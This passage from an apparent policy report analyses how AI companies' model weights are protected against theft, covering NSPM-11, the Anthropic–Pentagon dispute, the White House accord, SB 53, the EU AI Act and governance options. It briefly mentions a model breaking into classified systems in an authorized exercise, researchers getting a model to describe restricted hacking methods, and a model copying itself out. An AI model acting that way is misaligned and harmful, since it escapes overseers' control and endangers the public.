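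But the government has other powers over AI companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cited national security and told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Anthropic withdrew them from commercial users within hours, IBTimes UK reported. The department may have had a good reason, since Amazon researchers had reportedly gotten one of the models to describe restricted hacking methods. Still, a company that has seen this happen may not feel entirely free to turn down a request from the NSA.

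Companies also have bargaining power because, as Nguyen and Horowitz describe, the government depends on them. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview during the ban supports this, but that dependence mainly helps companies whose models the agencies badly want. A smaller developer or a data-center operator would have much less to offer.

### Whether a company in a dispute gets less protection

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives foreign spies no reason to leave the company alone. It may even make Anthropic's models more attractive to them, since it has made public how much the US government values the models. But three of the four officials who must develop security partnerships under NSPM-11 run the Pentagon, a part of it, or the Energy Department, and these agencies were among the first to react to Trump's order in February. For example, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told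 its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company.

The Pentagon's designation restricts what it and its contractors buy. It does not forbid the NSA to warn Anthropic about hackers. The losses are more likely to be indirect:

- Anthropic could lose a contractor's access to stronger encryption devices and trusted chip factories.
- A top-secret facility clearance normally depends on having classified work to do. If Anthropic's work ended, it could eventually lose the clearance, and with it an easy way to receive secret warnings.
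- Officials who see a company as hostile may be slower to call it, and its security staff may hesitate to show them a weakness.

The government can reply that NSPM-11 allows for this problem. Agencies may make exceptions to the rule on ending contracts, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the reasons Trump listed. Each exception lasts up to a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

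An exception would let an agency keep a contract to exchange warnings with a company it is otherwise cutting off. But no agency has to grant an exception, and a company could not rely on one for work that takes several years, such as joint research or the design of a secure building. An agency head might also hesitate to sign a letter to the White House on behalf of a company the president had publicly attacked.

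Anthropic and the government have so far kept talking despite the dispute. Amodei met White House officials in April to discuss Mythos, and both sides called the talks productive. In June Trump said he no longer saw Amodei as a threat to national security, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic also attended the White House meeting in August on reviewing models before release. There is no public evidence that an agency withheld a warning or refused help with security because of the dispute, though such a refusal would probably stay private.

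Critics worry more about the effect on other companies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic in the California case, and civil-liberties groups with very different politics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, joined the brief. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called the Pentagon's process a sham because Hegseth announced the result four days before he formally decided it. They also warned that companies would stop adopting safeguards if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

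The best-known signers served under Democratic presidents, so the administration can dismiss them as opponents. But the public record confirms their point about timing, and Lin reached a similar conclusion about the motive. Their prediction about safeguards is harder to test. Anthropic has kept its two limits even though it says doing so costs it billions of dollars in business, but a company with less money might give in, or might avoid the agencies and go without their help.

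### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

A company that shares its secrets with the NSA also needs to know how well the agency protects them. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

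The remark spread online as news that an AI model had breached the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of The Economist, who had quoted Warner, confirmed that the quotation was accurate but said it had lost crucial context. IBTimes UK explains that Mythos was taking part in an authorized exercise on government networks. Mike Belshe, who runs BitGo, said the claim that the NSA had confirmed the story was false, since the agency has made no official statement.

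These objections apply more to the online version than to Warner's own account. Neither man is reported to have denied that the test took place or that it went badly. But Warner was repeating a private conversation, and he was arguing for faster testing of AI models, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. It is also unclear which systems he meant and how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the model may have started inside them, as a disloyal employee would. If so, the result is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could get in.

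Even with those doubts, the claim fits RAND's finding that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. If the NSA attacked its own side's networks to find weaknesses before an enemy did, that is a small point in its favor, since AI companies need this kind of exercise. An NSA report on a data center's weak points would also be very useful to a thief. Before agreeing to an inspection, a company should ask where the agency will keep the report, who can read it and when the agency will destroy it.

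## What would oblige a company to strengthen its own security

NSPM-11 offers AI companies help without asking anything of them, and the guidance that Congress ordered in section 6601 will only be advice. A company could accept both and leave its own defenses as they are. Other arrangements may push it to do more. They can bind a company in four ways:

- A legal duty: Lawmakers order the company to do something, and a regulator or court can punish it if it doesn't.
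- A condition of a contract: The company accepts a requirement in return for something it wants, such as government business, and can lose that business if it breaks the requirement.
- A public promise: The company announces what it will do. Breaking the promise may embarrass it, but it can usually rewrite the promise instead.
- Money already spent: The company has paid for something, such as a shielded building, that it would be wasteful not to use.

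The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must act | What they must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 partnerships and section 6601 guidance | No company | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House accord (promise) | The six companies that signed | Control and audit how their models behave | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Bad publicity |
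| A company's own safety framework (promise) | The company that wrote it | Whatever the current version promises | Mostly the company | Bad publicity |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
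| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (law) | Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU | Give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" protection | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Pentagon cybersecurity rules (contract) | Contractors that hold sensitive defense information | Protect that information | The Pentagon and independent assessors | Possible loss of contracts |
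| Secure chips or buildings (money spent) | The company that ordered them | Pay for them | The supplier | Wasted money |

### What the White House accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

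None of the accord's four layers mentions theft or model weights. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the layers at length. Under the first, companies monitor what their models can do and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could therefore approve all of a company's controls even if its data center was poorly protected against theft.

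The accord might still help a little, because some measures that contain a model also make its weights harder to steal. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, slows both a thief and a model copying itself out.

The audits may also be hard to compare. The government will not appoint an auditor, and the accord does not set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same controls. The audits were not a new commitment for some signers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators.

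The list of signers also omits Amazon and Microsoft, even though both run data centers that AI companies rent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That seems unlikely to happen soon, because the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If Congress did copy the four layers into law, it would have to add protection against theft.

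### Promises that companies can rewrite

Several companies have published frameworks that promise stronger security as their models become more capable. These promises are more relevant than the accord, but they are hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of security standards. The companies also differed in how they assessed their models, when they required more security and which measures they planned to take.

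A company can change its own promises, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It narrowed the policy's security standard in May 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have blocked either change, and both made the policy easier to meet. A government that relied on the old policy to keep model weights safe would have had no remedy. However, a company that could never revise its promises might make fewer of them.

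### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. If the company breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

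The law usefully addresses unreleased weights, which are the ones a foreign state would most likely have to steal. But it doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company that describes modest measures and carries them out has complied. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. And it can keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

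SB 53's reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions model theft, accidental leaks, and physical and digital access controls. Since the Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, this duty could extend to a data center in Texas.

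The possible fine is also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Act's weakness is that it does not define "adequate". The Commission can demand documents and test a model, but it would learn little from either about the guards and fences at a site overseas. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may fall outside it.

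Neither law provides for routine inspections of data centers, so a regulator might learn of weak security only after a breach or from a whistleblower. Illinois SB 315 is about audits, which California does not require. Audits would protect weights only if the auditor tested the defenses. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed its own framework would approve a company that followed a weak one.

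State laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal was still not law in July.

### Contracts and money already spent

A company that works for the Pentagon accepts security rules, but those rules protect the government's information, and the company might keep its most valuable weights on other machines. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services. The companies can therefore sell to the government without applying the full set of federal controls where they develop the models.

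Spending on security can commit a company more firmly than a promise, even without the threat of a fine. Once a company has paid for a shielded building, it saves little by not using the shielding. If its chips have confidential computing built in, switching the feature on costs much less than adding it later would have.

Spending early on security equipment commits a company to owning it but not to using it, and the inconvenience lasts as long as the equipment is in use. Managers who want faster research could replace an outflow limiter with a looser one or let more people into the secure area. Early spending therefore works best for measures that are expensive to build but easy to work with. When rules slow researchers down every day, someone needs to check that the company follows them.

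### Four ways to govern AI security

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and looked at how authorities and industry groups have made companies adopt security measures in fields such as nuclear power, health care and electricity. They sketched three systems for making AI companies meet common standards, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

Congress could make the standards compulsory. Under this option, a body in the Commerce Department would sort developers by how much computing power they used in training. Those that used more than 10^26 operations would have to plan for attacks by foreign states, undergo regular audits and let government testers try to break in. They would report serious incidents within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million, and the regulator could halt the training of new models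 until the company fixed the problem.

This system would cover every high-risk developer and could set the strictest requirements. It would also cost companies the most, might shut out smaller ones and would require expertise that the government may lack. The closest precedents are nuclear power, where a plant can lose its license for poor security, and the chemical industry. For chemical plants, the Department of Homeland Security set 18 security goals and let each plant choose how to meet them. But a 2020 review found that the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. AI hardware changes so quickly that guidance that old would be nearly useless. The department's legal authority for the program expired in 2023.

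The White House could set up a narrower system without new legislation by requiring AI companies to get security approval before they sell to federal agencies. Independent assessors would examine each company, and approval would last a set period, such as two years. The model is FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP has had trouble keeping up with demand, and some agencies used unapproved services rather than wait.

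The security required for approval would depend on how sensitive the government's data was, and a model that handled secret or top-secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. Mitch and colleagues' compulsory system would ask less of every company, aiming for roughly SL3 to SL4. If RAND was right in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, agencies would have to grant exceptions or stop using frontier models for secret work. The approval system would also no longer bind any company that stopped selling to the government, including one the government had cut off over a different dispute, as it did with Anthropic.

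AI companies could instead found their own certification body. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept outside audits, and the body would publish the names of those that passed. The companies know their own systems best and could update the rules quickly. But they might also make the rules easy to meet to keep members from leaving.

The electricity industry tried a similar approach after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada. Its industry group ran a voluntary system for decades but could not force companies to comply, and some did not fully follow the standards. Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI companies and lawmakers would be making a mistake if they waited for a disaster of their own, because the model weights might already have been stolen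 by then.

The last option is self-regulation with government help, which is close to what NSPM-11 offers. Each company would decide how much security to have. Mitch and colleagues rate this option low on both the security it would achieve and the chance that companies would comply. Its main advantage is that it places no burden on companies.

These ratings are informed judgments. The researchers had too little public data to tell which systems produced the best security, and they interviewed few people who were working at AI companies. The evidence is much better for another of their findings, that companies often fail to meet requirements when nobody independent checks:

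- The US health department at first relied mostly on health-care organizations to assess their own protection of patient data. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit found that some had not even set up a second proof of identity besides a password, which is an SL1 measure. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

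AI companies may do better than a small clinic or parts supplier because they have more money and more skilled engineers. But the defense contractors had signed agreements to meet their standards, whereas AI companies have often only published promises on their websites.

### Whether AI should count as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The government could then name a lead agency for AI, decide which companies belong to the sector, set up ways for them to coordinate, and develop security standards for them. ARI defines the sector broadly to include model developers, data centers, makers of specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users.

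A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has proposed four tests for adding a sector:

- Its parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- A disruption would be debilitating.
- Existing rules and institutions do not manage the risks well enough.
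- The sector would benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

AI does well on the third test because no agency leads the defense of AI data centers and no common standard exists. Whether it meets the second is more debatable. ARI shows that hospitals, banks, energy companies and the military increasingly use AI, but heavy use doesn't prove that an outage would be debilitating, since some users could switch to another model or do without for a while. ARI argues more convincingly that a few companies make the models everyone else builds on, so one flaw could affect many users at once.

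The definition also fits sabotage better than theft. Cutting the cooling to a data center stops its services, whereas copying the weights leaves everything running, and the harm comes later from what the thief does with the model. Officials could still address theft after making the designation, because ARI counts model weights as part of the sector, but theft would not be the easiest justification for the designation.

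A designation alone would not oblige a company to do anything, so ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements for AI infrastructure. Power companies have compulsory standards because Congress passed the 2005 law. For AI, a designation would mostly settle who was in charge and whom a company should call, which would still be useful.

### Does public help replace private effort?

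Skeptics worry that companies will do less to secure themselves if agencies help them. Supporters expect companies to do more, because help can make security cheaper and show a company how serious the threat is. A simplified example shows how either could happen.

Suppose a company thinks it has a 10 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and that a theft would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. A monitoring system that halved the chance of theft would save it $50 million a year, so the company would buy the system for $40 million a year. If the NSA offered equally good monitoring for free, the expected loss would fall to $50 million. Adding the company's own system would then save only another $25 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. The chance of theft would be 5 percent, the same as if the company had bought its own system without the NSA's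 help, but taxpayers would be paying for the monitoring.

Suppose the same company had rejected an isolated network, which would also halve the chance of theft but cost $120 million a year. The NSA gives its executives a secret briefing, and they conclude that the chance of theft is actually 30 percent. The expected loss rises to $300 million. The network would now cut that loss by $150 million, which is more than it costs, so the company has a good reason to build it.

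The effect on a company's own security spending therefore depends on the kind of help. If an agency does a job the company could do itself, such as watching for ordinary intruders, it may replace some of that spending. If it reveals a threat or supplies something the company cannot buy, it is more likely to increase spending. Some help, such as a government attack exercise, does both, because it reveals weaknesses but a good result might persuade managers that they can stop spending.

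Evidence from other sectors is indirect, because none of the cases that Mitch and colleagues studied shows what companies would have spent without help. The payment card industry gives some support to the skeptics. Businesses that handle card data can use outside scans to show that they meet its standards, but researchers found that some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses still received certificates. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they have met every requirement. A company that had passed an NSA inspection could make the same mistake.

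Supporters can point to the computer makers that fixed a known flaw after the NSA warned them in 2010. Advice can also help. Inspectors of chemical plants worked with each site on its security plan, and the health department gave small clinics tools for assessing their risks. Both programs also came with legal requirements, so it is hard to tell how much the advice achieved on its own.

Defense contractors are the closest comparison to AI companies, and their record suggests that offering help is not enough. The Pentagon had been extending its threat-sharing program to the defense industry for years before the 2019 audit found basic security failures. It isn't known whether the audited contractors took part. But better intelligence about foreign hackers would not have made up for a contractor's failure to require multifactor authentication, a cheap safeguard it could easily have added itself.

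Government help could plausibly lead companies to do less themselves where it covers routine services, but there is little reason to expect this from secret intelligence and advanced testing. The bigger problem may be that help cannot give a company a motive to defend against attacks that would do it little harm, as in Nevo's example of a back door meant for wartime.

### Attaching conditions to help

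An agency could reduce both problems by asking for stronger security in return for its help. In several of the systems that Mitch and colleagues studied, a company gets a benefit, such as a license or the right to do classified work, and loses it if its security lapses. Under NSPM-11, an agency and a company could write such conditions into a research agreement or another contract. Companies could choose whether to accept the offer, but the conditions would be binding on those that did.

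The conditions could match the help:

- Before government testers attack a data center, the company agrees to fix what they find by a deadline. In their compulsory system, Mitch and colleagues suggest 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones.
- Before an agency helps to monitor a network, the company installs measures it can manage alone, such as an outflow limit and a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations.
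- Before engineers start joint research on a secure device, the company agrees to use the device within a set time if it works.

An independent assessor should check that the company has done its part. The NSA could do this itself, but it might be reluctant to suspend a company whose models it wanted to use.

Requiring specific security measures would be better than requiring a certain level of spending, because a company could meet a spending requirement by relabeling ordinary engineering costs as security, and a wasteful company would look more committed than an efficient one. The requirements should also fit the company's size. Many small firms told researchers that the rules for defense contractors were a serious barrier to getting Pentagon work, and an AI company's small suppliers may be the ones that most need help.

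Conditions work only if the company wants the help enough to accept them. A large AI company can hire its own testers, so it might turn down an ordinary inspection that came with deadlines. It would find it harder to refuse help that only the government can supply, such as records for vetting, NSA-certified encryption devices or test attacks that use secret methods. Agencies should therefore attach their strictest conditions to that help.

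Agencies should not attach conditions to urgent warnings. If the NSA learns that hackers are about to steal a company's weights, keeping quiet because the company missed a deadline would punish everyone the stolen model might harm. A warning also takes little effort to give, and it may finally persuade the company to spend more on its own defenses.
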